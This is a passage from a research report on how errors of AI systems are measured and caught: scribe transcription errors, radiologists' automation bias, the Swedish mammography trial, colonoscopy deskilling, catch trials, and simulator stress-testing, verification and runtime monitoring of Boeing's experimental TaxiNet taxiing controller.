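Deleting the audio also prevents audits. Topaz, in an interview with Medical Economics (2025), advised hospitals to check notes against what people said, track accuracy for different patient groups, and ask patients whether their notes are right. Without recordings, only the last is straightforward. A hospital could keep the audio for a few weeks or, with patients' consent, keep a random sample for longer. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that 27 scribes are in use in the English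 health service and that none is regulated as a medical device, so such checks depend largely on the buyer.

Software can do part of the checking before anyone deletes the recording. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* proposes comparing the output of several recognisers and sending a person the passages where they differ. This method needs no correct transcript, and the doctor can check a few doubtful sentences instead of the whole note. It would miss errors that all the recognisers share, which are more likely if developers trained some of them on the output of others.

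### The time saved

The best evidence of benefit comes from *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX, Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5 percent less time on documentation than those without a scribe. According to 24x7, their average time per note fell 15 percent, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, so some of that drop would apparently have happened without the scribe.

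A 9.5 percent saving is about 26 seconds a note, or 11 minutes over 25 visits. This is useful but small, and replaying half a minute of each recording would take up all the time saved.

Doctors seem to value scribes for more than the time they save. Both products in the trial showed signs of reducing burnout, though larger trials would have to confirm this. In the British survey, 80 percent of users said they spent less time on documentation, and 70 percent said the scribe reduced their mental workload. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that the cardiologists who wrote it noticed they made more eye contact with patients because they were no longer typing. A doctor who listens better may learn something they would have missed while typing, and counting errors in notes would not measure that benefit.

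### One lost word

The standard measure of a recogniser is its word error rate. It compares the transcript with a correct one and counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript

Suppose a doctor dictates these 20 words: "The patient has had no chest pain since Tuesday and wants to keep taking the same two tablets every morning." Two recognisers make different mistakes, which a doctor then rates for potential harm from 0 to 5:

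| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The patient has had chest pain since Tuesday and wants to keep taking the same two tablets every morning." | 1 deletion | 5 percent | 5 |
| "Patient has had no chest pain since Tuesday and wants to keep on taking the same two tablets each morning." | 1 deletion, 1 insertion, 1 substitution | 15 percent | 0 |

The transcript with the lower error rate reverses the meaning and could send a healthy patient to hospital. Losing that one "no" from a 1,500-word consultation would add less than 0.07 percentage points to the error rate. For a recording of silence, the error rate is undefined, because the correct transcript has no words and the formula divides by zero.

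Counting wrong facts instead of wrong words helps, but it still treats serious and minor errors alike. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, or 2 percent. In one of these errors, it recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies, which counted the same as a mistake in a date of birth.

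A measure weighted by harm would separate such cases. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians to rate each error from 0, for negligible risk, to 5, for serious and imminent risk. But their overall score can still hide the worst errors, as averages easily do. Each note gets one severity rating for each of four types of error, and its score is 4 minus 0.2 times the sum of those ratings. A single error of severity 5 therefore lowers the score by 1 point, as much as three errors of severity 1 and one of severity 2 combined. They also reported the share of notes with a severe error, which is more informative.

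The weight should also reflect whether the doctor is likely to catch the error:

expected harm = severity × chance that nobody corrects the error in time

The cardiologists' scribe once turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch word for "plant care". Another draft contained the advice "continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described their cancer treatment. If both errors have a severity of 4, but doctors miss the first 2 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the expected harm is 0.08 for the first and 1.2 for the second. These percentages are invented, but a hospital could estimate real ones by planting known errors in practice drafts and counting how many its doctors miss.

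Severity ratings are subjective, and clinicians may not even agree on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement scored only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several people would therefore have to rate each error, making severity slower and more expensive to measure than word error rate, which a computer can calculate instantly once it has a correct transcript.

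## Image readers who follow a wrong machine

A hospital can't measure how often its doctors miss a machine's mistakes unless someone already knows which outputs are wrong. Researchers can solve this in an experiment by writing the mistakes themselves. Radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays and other scans, are good subjects because the image stays on the screen while they decide, so those who accept a wrong suggestion had the evidence in view. A driver in fog, by contrast, has too little time to catch a mistake, and a doctor checking a scribe's note may have no recording to compare it with.

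### Twelve wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and give each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how likely cancer is. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

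| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested its readers only on those cases would hardly notice the difference between the groups. Even the very experienced readers got fewer than half the cases right when the suggestion was wrong.

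A reader who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70 percent on those 40 mammograms. By the averages in the table, the inexperienced readers scored about 62 percent, the moderately experienced 64 and the very experienced 71. The very experienced readers therefore did about as well as if they had accepted every suggestion. The other two groups did worse because they accepted many wrong suggestions and also overruled about a fifth of the right ones.

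*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals, because the system was simulated. A real product that was wrong 30 percent of the time would probably not stay in use for long, and readers might check a more accurate one even less. On the other hand, the readers may have been less careful than they are at work, because no patient's health depended on the answers.

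The comparison also doesn't show how the radiologists would have done on the same mammograms with no suggestion. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) includes that baseline for brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in 20 cases with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable without the AI's marks but only 23 percent with them. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60 to 47 percent, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63. This is more encouraging about experience than the mammography result, but each percentage comes from only 30 readings by about three readers.

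*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gave trainee radiologists AI estimates of breast-cancer risk, some of them wrong. Because a reader could get the diagnosis right and still follow the machine on what to do about it, the study scored the category and the recommended treatment or follow-up separately. It counted matching the AI's mistake on either one as automation bias.

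Doctors also make the opposite error of rejecting AI output that is correct. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) reports that examiners assessing Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer, disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16 percent of cases. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the indications. Experienced readers may follow incorrect AI output less often partly because they are less inclined to follow AI output at all.

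### Warnings, first opinions and confidence scores

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) reports three experiments in which people classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and finds that warnings reduced how much of its bias they adopted. The samples, diseases and AI were all fictitious. Warnings may have less effect on a radiologist who has seen a real system give thousands of correct answers.

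Another remedy is to have readers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists why they revised their first reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the category, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted its judgement more than their own. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Judging first gives a hospital a useful record of the reader's independent judgement, but it doesn't stop the reader from deferring afterwards.

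According to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, Dratsch proposed showing readers how confident the system is. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) proposes the same for young pathologists, whom it found the most vulnerable to over-reliance. The endoscopy study suggests using systems that explain their decisions, mainly to make experts less suspicious, but explanations could make wrong answers more persuasive as well as right ones.

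Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, in effect tested confidence scores on 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. For some cases they also saw an AI's predictions, for others the patient's clinical history, and for others both. The AI gave a probability for each disease rather than a verdict, so the radiologists could see how uncertain it was.

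The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, measured against the pooled opinion of five specialists. Most of the radiologists would have improved by copying it, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI gave a disease a probability close to zero, and less accurate when it gave a middling one. In one version of the experiment, 35 radiologists read every case first without the AI and then with it. The researchers report that their main results hold across the versions.

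### Why a second reading of the same image is hard to use

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist combines two sources of evidence. It uses the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds before

Someone who reasons correctly would set both weights to 1 and count the AI's evidence only for what it adds to what they already know. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

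For example, take a disease that 10 percent of patients have. The radiologist puts its probability at 20 percent for this patient, and the AI puts it at 40. If the AI's prediction were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds by 6:

(0.40 / 0.60) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 6

With the estimated weights, the radiologist's new odds are:

6^0.26 × (0.20 / 0.80)^0.88 = 0.47

That is a probability of 32 percent. But if the AI is responding to a faint shadow the radiologist has already considered, its prediction adds little, and the right answer may still be 20 percent or less. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their estimates when the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60 percent, though correct reasoning would have lowered them.

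Readers can give the AI too little weight overall and still rely on it in the wrong cases, so the findings of Agarwal and colleagues are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weight readers gave to all predictions, while Dratsch and colleagues measured what readers did when a suggestion was wrong. Telling readers to trust the machine more, or less, would then correct one error and worsen the other.

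### Giving each case to the person or the machine

If radiologists are bad at combining an AI's prediction with their own reading of an image, a hospital could stop asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues argue that radiologists should work "next to as opposed to with AI". The AI would decide the cases where its prediction is clear, and radiologists would read most of the others without seeing its prediction.

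They calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and AI for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. When a missed case is very costly, radiologists read 51 percent of cases, mostly without AI. This reduces the cost of errors compared with having an unassisted radiologist read everything, and it saves an average of about $4.90 per case out of the $10 a radiologist's reading costs. Full automation does less well because radiologists are better than the AI where it is uncertain. Radiologists can also use the clinical history, which the AI did not have and which brought their assessments 4 percent closer to the specialists' opinion.

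The argument for assigning each case to either the AI or a radiologist is weaker if radiologists can learn to use the AI. Those in the study saw 50 examples of its output before they began, far fewer than they would see in a month of ordinary work. Agarwal and colleagues accept that if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI. They also consider one disease at a time and assume that radiologists would read the same way if they knew they were getting only the cases that were hard for the AI.

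Dividing cases between the AI and radiologists also means that no radiologist reviews the cases the AI decides. The division works well if the AI's errors fall mostly among its uncertain predictions, which radiologists read. But a systematic error that the AI makes with high confidence would reach patients every time.

### The Swedish screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), a large trial in southwest Sweden, tested a less drastic division of work, in which at least one person still read every mammogram. In standard screening, two radiologists read each one. In MASAI, an AI system sorted the mammograms into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

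The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last round.

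| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |
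| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened while doing 44 percent fewer readings, and the false-positive rate was practically the same. Because the trial randomly assigned women to each kind of screening, this is much stronger evidence about patients than any of the reader experiments.

The evidence on missed cancers is less clear. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for this observed difference runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not more than 20 percent worse, but it did not show that the method prevents interval cancers.

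The rates in the table amount to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Later screening would probably have found some of the other additional cancers, and some might never have caused harm. The additional invasive cancers were mainly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, so finding them early may still help, but it will take longer to know.

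The trial and the mammography experiment are compatible. Say that a system raises readers' accuracy by some amount when it is right, and lowers it by some amount when it is wrong. It helps overall if:

error rate < gain when right / (gain when right + loss when wrong)

If, to use invented figures, the gain is 5 percentage points when the system is right and the loss is 40 when it is wrong, the system helps as long as it is wrong in fewer than 11 percent of cases. It would do harm at the 30 percent error rate that Dratsch and colleagues chose. A system that is rarely wrong can therefore improve screening even if readers seldom catch its mistakes. The MASAI results do not show how often readers caught them. An interval cancer may follow a scan that the AI rated as low risk and the only reader then cleared.

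### Skill after three months with AI

A system that helps people while it is running may still make them worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

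In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It then turned on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

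With the AI on, the rate was 25.3 percent. A trial that compared only the later examinations would have made the AI appear to raise the rate from 22.4 to 25.3 percent. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors' rate was 28.4 percent, though the gap between 28.4 and 25.3 percent could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such comparisons may have exaggerated the AI's benefit in earlier colonoscopy trials. The same could happen in any trial where people accustomed to the AI also do the readings without it.

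The study did not assign doctors or periods at random, and much else changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and busier doctors might have spent less time on it.

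In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. He thinks they may have changed their habits instead. This seems more likely, and the remedy would differ. A doctor who has started to wait for the marker may need only a reminder to search, while one who can no longer recognise an adenoma needs retraining.

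By contrast, *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a longer study in which 53 endoscopists did 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. When working without AI, endoscopists who already had high detection rates continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. This study was not randomised either, but its results are hard to reconcile with a general and lasting loss of skill.

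Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation" because a doctor who relies on the AI to spot growths may have more attention for exposing the whole lining of the bowel, which the AI cannot do. They think this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the old skill disappear, and they recommend regular sessions with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

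### Planting errors to measure the miss rate

Sessions with the AI off show how well a doctor works alone, but not how often the doctor accepts the AI's mistakes. A hospital can measure that with catch trials, in which it hides test cases with known answers among the real ones. It might take an old mammogram from a woman with confirmed cancer, attach an AI result marking it clear, and put it in a radiologist's queue. The miss rate is the share of these cases that the radiologist reads as clear. Dratsch and colleagues' 12 wrong suggestions were catch trials in a laboratory.

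Catch trials may also keep readers alert, because one planted error in every 100 cases gives them a regular reason to check even if the AI seldom errs. Telling readers afterwards which planted errors they missed would show them that checking is worth the effort.

The number needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For 95 percent confidence, the usual formula is:

number of cases = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

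Here p is the expected miss rate and E the margin of error. For a miss rate of about 20 percent, measured to within 5 percentage points:

1.96² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.05² ≈ 246

So if a reader misses 49 of 246 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 15 and 25 percent. If the hospital has no idea what to expect, it should plan for 50 percent, which takes 385 cases. Smaller numbers give much rougher answers:

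| Planted errors | Margin of error at a miss rate of 20 percent |
|---|---|
| 12 | about 23 points |
| 25 | about 16 points |
| 62 | about 10 points |
| 246 | about 5 points |

Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists took 2.8 minutes per patient, and at that rate 246 cases take about eleven and a half hours. If one case a day is instead planted among the 100 images a radiologist reads, the same cases take 246 working days, or about a year. Ten radiologists could share the cases and finish in five weeks, with about 25 each. That would give a good estimate for the team but a poor one for any single member, and readers differed widely in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

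A hospital also needs to measure separately how often radiologists catch each kind of AI error, because a radiologist who usually notices a false mark on a healthy breast may still miss a cancer that the AI has left unmarked. Measuring both rates to within 5 percentage points could take nearly 500 cases.

Planting cancers to measure how many radiologists miss also changes the work being measured. In the Swedish trial, 7 or 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer that screening found or that appeared in the interval afterwards. One planted cancer per 100 mammograms adds 10 per 1,000, which more than doubles the number a radiologist sees. Readers who expect more cancer may search harder and recall more healthy women. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined the effect of high prevalence using a set in which half the mammograms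 came from women with cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. If a hospital plants cases for one month and then stops, the miss rate it measured may be lower than the rate in the months that follow.

The planted cases also have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, but a hospital can copy only the mistakes that somebody has already found. If the AI regularly misses a kind of tumour and nobody has noticed, no planted case will include that kind, and readers may miss it far more often than the measured 20 percent.

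## An aircraft steered by a neural network: finding failures before they happen

Engineers who build aircraft systems can look for unknown errors in a simulator, where running an aircraft off the runway thousands of times hurts no one. Many researchers have practised this on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway.

TaxiNet combines a neural network with a handwritten controller. The network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. The controller sets the steering from those two estimates. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports that Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The paper describes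 the system as a simple prototype not intended for deployment.

### Why accuracy on single pictures is not enough

A standard test on held-back pictures gives the network's average error, but not what the errors do to the aircraft over time. Let e be the aircraft's sideways position in metres, and suppose the network's estimate is always wrong by the same amount, b. The controller steers back towards the line in proportion to the estimate:

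de/dt = −k(e + b)

Here k sets how strongly the controller corrects. The sideways movement stops when e = −b, so a constant error of 2 metres leaves the aircraft 2 metres off the centreline for good. From a starting position e₀, the aircraft follows this path:

e(t) = −b + (e₀ + b) × exp(−kt)

A larger k makes the second term vanish sooner but does not affect the first, so a stronger controller still brings the aircraft to the wrong line, just faster.

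Random errors behave differently. If they average zero and vary independently from one picture to the next, they push the aircraft left and right and largely cancel. Suppose the controller removes a tenth of the estimated offset after each picture, and the network's errors have a standard deviation of σ. The aircraft's position then has a standard deviation of:

σ × √(0.1 / 1.9) ≈ 0.23σ

A test on single pictures would give the same score to two networks that are both wrong by an average of 1.6 metres per picture. The first always errs by 1.6 metres in the same direction, which keeps the aircraft permanently outside Boeing's limit. The second makes random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the aircraft stays within the limit about 99.9 percent of the time.

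Real errors usually fall somewhere in between. A shadow may mislead the network for several seconds, during which the error acts like a constant one.

Errors in the angle matter too. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used this steering rule, with angles in degrees:

steering angle = −0.74 × position − 0.44 × heading

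If the position estimate is perfect but the heading estimate is always 1 degree off, the two terms balance when the aircraft is about 0.6 metres from the centreline. A constant heading error of just over 2.5 degrees would take the aircraft past the 1.5-metre limit.

TaxiNet also works in a closed loop, so each steering mistake changes the next picture. A small error can carry the aircraft to a position where the network is less accurate, and the larger errors there can carry it further. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found that the network caused more failures near the edges of the runway. The camera is on the right wing, so pictures from equal distances left and right of the centreline are not mirror images. In one simulated run, the network steered the aircraft off the runway.

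### Listing the ways each part can fail

Failure mode and effects analysis is one of the oldest ways to look for trouble in a design. Engineers go through the parts one at a time, list how each can fail, and write down the effect and how anyone would detect it. Many versions score each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiply:

risk priority = severity × frequency × difficulty of detection

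Nobody appears to have published such an analysis of TaxiNet. However, Fremont and colleagues' simulations supply several rows for one, and *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), which uses the same kind of taxiing system as its example, supplies the last:

| Part | Failure | Effect | Possible means of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Misreads pictures that include the aircraft's own shadow | Erratic tracking on clear afternoons | Position estimate from GPS |
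| Network | Misreads pictures where a crossing runway hides the markings | Aircraft leaves the runway | Map of the crossings |
| Network | Misreads dim early-morning pictures | Aircraft fails to follow the centreline | Check on brightness |
| Controller | Steers away from the centreline for no reason | Aircraft drifts sideways | Position estimate from GPS |

The method takes few resources and can begin before anyone has built anything, but it can include only failures that somebody thinks of. The failure caused by the shadow was hard to foresee. Fremont and colleagues were surprised that TaxiNet did badly at two or three in the afternoon, when the pictures were bright and clear, and they worked out the reason only after thousands of simulated runs.

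The scores are also unreliable for a learned system. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of other valves, but they have no such record for a network they trained last month. Multiplying the scores can also hide important differences. A runway departure scored 9, 2 and 5 and a needless stop scored 3, 6 and 5 both have a product of 90.

In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) extend the method to the points where a person and an AI system exchange information. For each exchange they ask, among other things, whether the system's errors have a persistent structure and whether a small change in the input greatly changes the output. Their example is a hypothetical assistant that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If its recommendation keeps changing or takes too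 long to understand, a busy controller might start to ignore it, or accept it without understanding it. The analysis identifies both dangers but does not estimate how likely they are.

### Hazards that involve the operator

An aircraft can leave the runway even if no part has broken. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is meant to find such cases. Analysts start from the accidents they want to avoid and map which people or systems control each process. They then ask how each command could be unsafe. It could be missing, be given when it does harm, come at the wrong time, or last too long or not long enough.

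If a pilot supervises TaxiNet and can press the brakes, it is unsafe for the pilot to fail to brake as the aircraft drifts, to brake in front of a landing aircraft, to brake too late to stop on the runway, or to release the brakes too soon. The next step is to ask how each could happen. A pilot might fail to brake because the cockpit display uses the network's own estimates. When a constant error in those estimates has taken the aircraft 2 metres off the line, the display shows it exactly on the line. The screen, the network's hardware and the pilot are all working as intended, so someone listing broken parts could easily miss this problem.

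*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) applied the method to a neural-network autopilot, closely related to TaxiNet, that flies an aircraft in formation with a piloted one. The autopilot had a separate safety system to prevent collisions, and the analysis included the lead pilot and the ground station. Such a study produces safety requirements and scenarios to test, but it cannot show that the network meets the requirements. Its results also depend on how well the analysts understand the work of the people involved.

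*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* describes the taxiing hazard as a chain of events. A controller fault or hidden markings can lead to an excessive sideways offset, which can lead to the aircraft leaving the runway. Excessive offsets are useful because engineers can count them long before an aircraft leaves the runway.

### Searching a simulator for failures

Boeing gave a university team, Fremont and colleagues, a trained version of TaxiNet without describing its training pictures, so the team did not know where the gaps in them might be. The team connected TaxiNet to X-Plane, a realistic flight simulator, and varied the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. To pass, it had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest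 of the 30-second run.

The aircraft passed only 55.2 percent of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1 percent. Most real taxiing starts from an easier position, so these figures are not accident rates. When the team reran failed tests with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, the controller passed every one, so the failures came from the network.

The team then confirmed that shadows were to blame for the afternoon failures by switching them off in the simulator, which removed the fluctuations. They also retrained the network in several ways, using training sets of the same size:

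| Version | Runs that passed | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2 percent | 9.1 percent |
| Retrained on pictures from random conditions | 82 percent | 3.9 percent |
| Retrained on pictures spread more evenly over the conditions | 83 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Retrained with extra pictures from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86 percent | 0.5 percent |

The last version did better at the crossing but worse than the other two retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the team further trained the version that had passed 82 percent of its runs, using added pictures of the crossing, and its pass rate fell to 73 percent. A fix for one failure can cause others, so a retrained network needs testing from the beginning.

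Random testing becomes inefficient when failures are rare. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained a small network for the same task and ran 400 simulations under four kinds of cloud. After 20 seconds the aircraft was never more than about 1 metre from the centreline. But a system that passes n independent tests could still have a failure rate as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. For 400 tests that is 0.75 percent, or 1 run in 133. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a failure.

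Adaptive stress testing looks for failures deliberately. A second learning program controls the disturbances and tries to find the most probable sequence that makes the aircraft fail:

maximise p(disturbance 1) × p(disturbance 2) × ... provided that the aircraft leaves the taxiway

Julian and colleagues' disturbances were small changes to the brightness of pixels. Even the shrunken pictures had 128 pixels, far too many to search blindly. So for each picture a verification tool called Marabou found the changes that would shift the steering most, and the search program chose only their strength and whether to push left or right. Smaller changes counted as more probable. With two choices at each step and one picture per second, the results were these:

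| Largest change to any pixel, as a share of the brightness range | Result |
|---|---|
| 2.7 percent | No failure found |
| 2.8 percent | Leaves the taxiway after 26 seconds |
| 3.5 percent | Leaves after 21 seconds |
| 4.0 percent | Leaves after 11 seconds |

At 3.5 percent, pushing steadily to the left was not enough. The search instead found changes that first turned the aircraft right and then swung it sharply left. Random changes of the same size never moved the aircraft more than 5 metres from the centreline.

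The failures also had an understandable cause. The network was easiest to mislead when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes. When Julian and colleagues repeated the same disturbances from different starting points, the runs that crossed in a gap reached the edge of the taxiway and the others stayed on it. An engineer could act on this, perhaps by adding a second camera on the left wing, which the researchers suggest testing.

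Fremont and colleagues say that failures caused by shadows and dim light are more meaningful than those caused by carefully chosen changes to pixels, because such lighting could easily arise in the real world. They are probably right that shadows and dim light are more common. But the pixel changes that fooled the smaller network mainly darkened the edge lines, and worn paint might have a similar effect.

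The formula also treats each second's disturbance as independent, so the probabilities it gives can be far too low. Suppose a disturbance strong enough to matter affects one picture in ten. By the formula, 26 in a row have a probability of 1 in 10²⁶. If a single stretch of worn paint causes all 26, the probability could be closer to 1 in 10. A search can prove that a failure exists in the simulator, but its estimate of the failure's probability is only as accurate as the model of the disturbances. If the search finds nothing, there may still be a failure it did not reach.

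### Proving that the aircraft stays on the runway

Formal verification means trying to prove that no failure exists within stated limits. Those limits are hard to state for a network that receives pictures, because nobody can write down every pattern of pixels that looks like a runway. It is much easier to specify a range of positions, such as all those within 10 metres of the centreline.

Katz and colleagues used a second neural network as a model of the camera. They trained it on 10,000 simulated pictures from a 200-metre stretch of runway. Given a position, a heading and two extra numbers, it generates a matching picture. The extra numbers cover variations such as how much of a dash is visible. The proof then has three steps:

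1. Join the picture generator to the steering network, which gives one function from four numbers to a steering angle.
2. Divide all combinations of position and heading into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, and calculate the smallest and largest steering angle possible in each.
3. Find every cell the aircraft could reach next. Mark the cells off the runway as unsafe, then mark any cell that could lead to a marked one, and repeat until nothing changes.

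In this model, an aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell cannot leave the runway. A marked cell does not prove that the aircraft would leave the runway, because the calculation deliberately overestimates where it could go.

The proof showed that the aircraft would stay on the runway from any starting position on it if its heading error was reasonably small. If it started within 10 degrees of the right heading, it would settle near the centre within 16 seconds and stay there. In the inconclusive cells on the runway, the aircraft was near an edge and pointing outward, so it probably had no room left to turn.

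This was the controller that Julian and colleagues had steered off the taxiway. The two results are compatible because the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, which do not include the ones with altered pixels. *SAVER* (2024) tested TaxiNet with random noise on every pixel, starting 5 metres from the centreline and 10 degrees off course. After 100 metres of taxiing, the probability that the aircraft was within 1 metre of the centreline was below 90 percent.

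Katz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They measured how closely the generator could reproduce each training picture, and in the worst case it drew the edge line at a slightly different angle. But the test did not cover conditions absent from the training pictures, and they left other weather and times of day to future work. Their proof could not have ruled out the shadow failures that Fremont and colleagues found in Boeing's network.

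Size is another obstacle. Julian and colleagues built their network with only 32 of the simple units that slow verification. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a version from industry with around 100 layers and more than two million adjustable numbers, and a proof about the smaller network does not apply to it.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) works out which sequences of position estimates would keep the aircraft safe, whatever network produced them, so it doesn't need to model the pictures. This doesn't show that the real network produces only those sequences, but engineers can check that while the network runs.

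*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) compares its own camera model with real test pictures for both taxiing and a car's emergency braking. It attempts a proof only for braking, which it describes as the benchmark that remains open. Taxiing may be nearly solved as a research exercise, but only with small pictures and good weather.

### A monitor with a trusted fallback

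Engineers can also limit the harm from failures they do not find in advance. In the Simplex design, a learned controller is normally in control while a separate runtime monitor checks for danger. If the monitor detects danger, a switch transfers control to a simpler fallback controller that engineers can verify by ordinary means. They then need to prove only that the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller work.

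Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes how Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment maker, did this for a learned taxiing system. The fallback was very simple, because an aircraft on the ground can slow down or stop. Four monitors watched the system:

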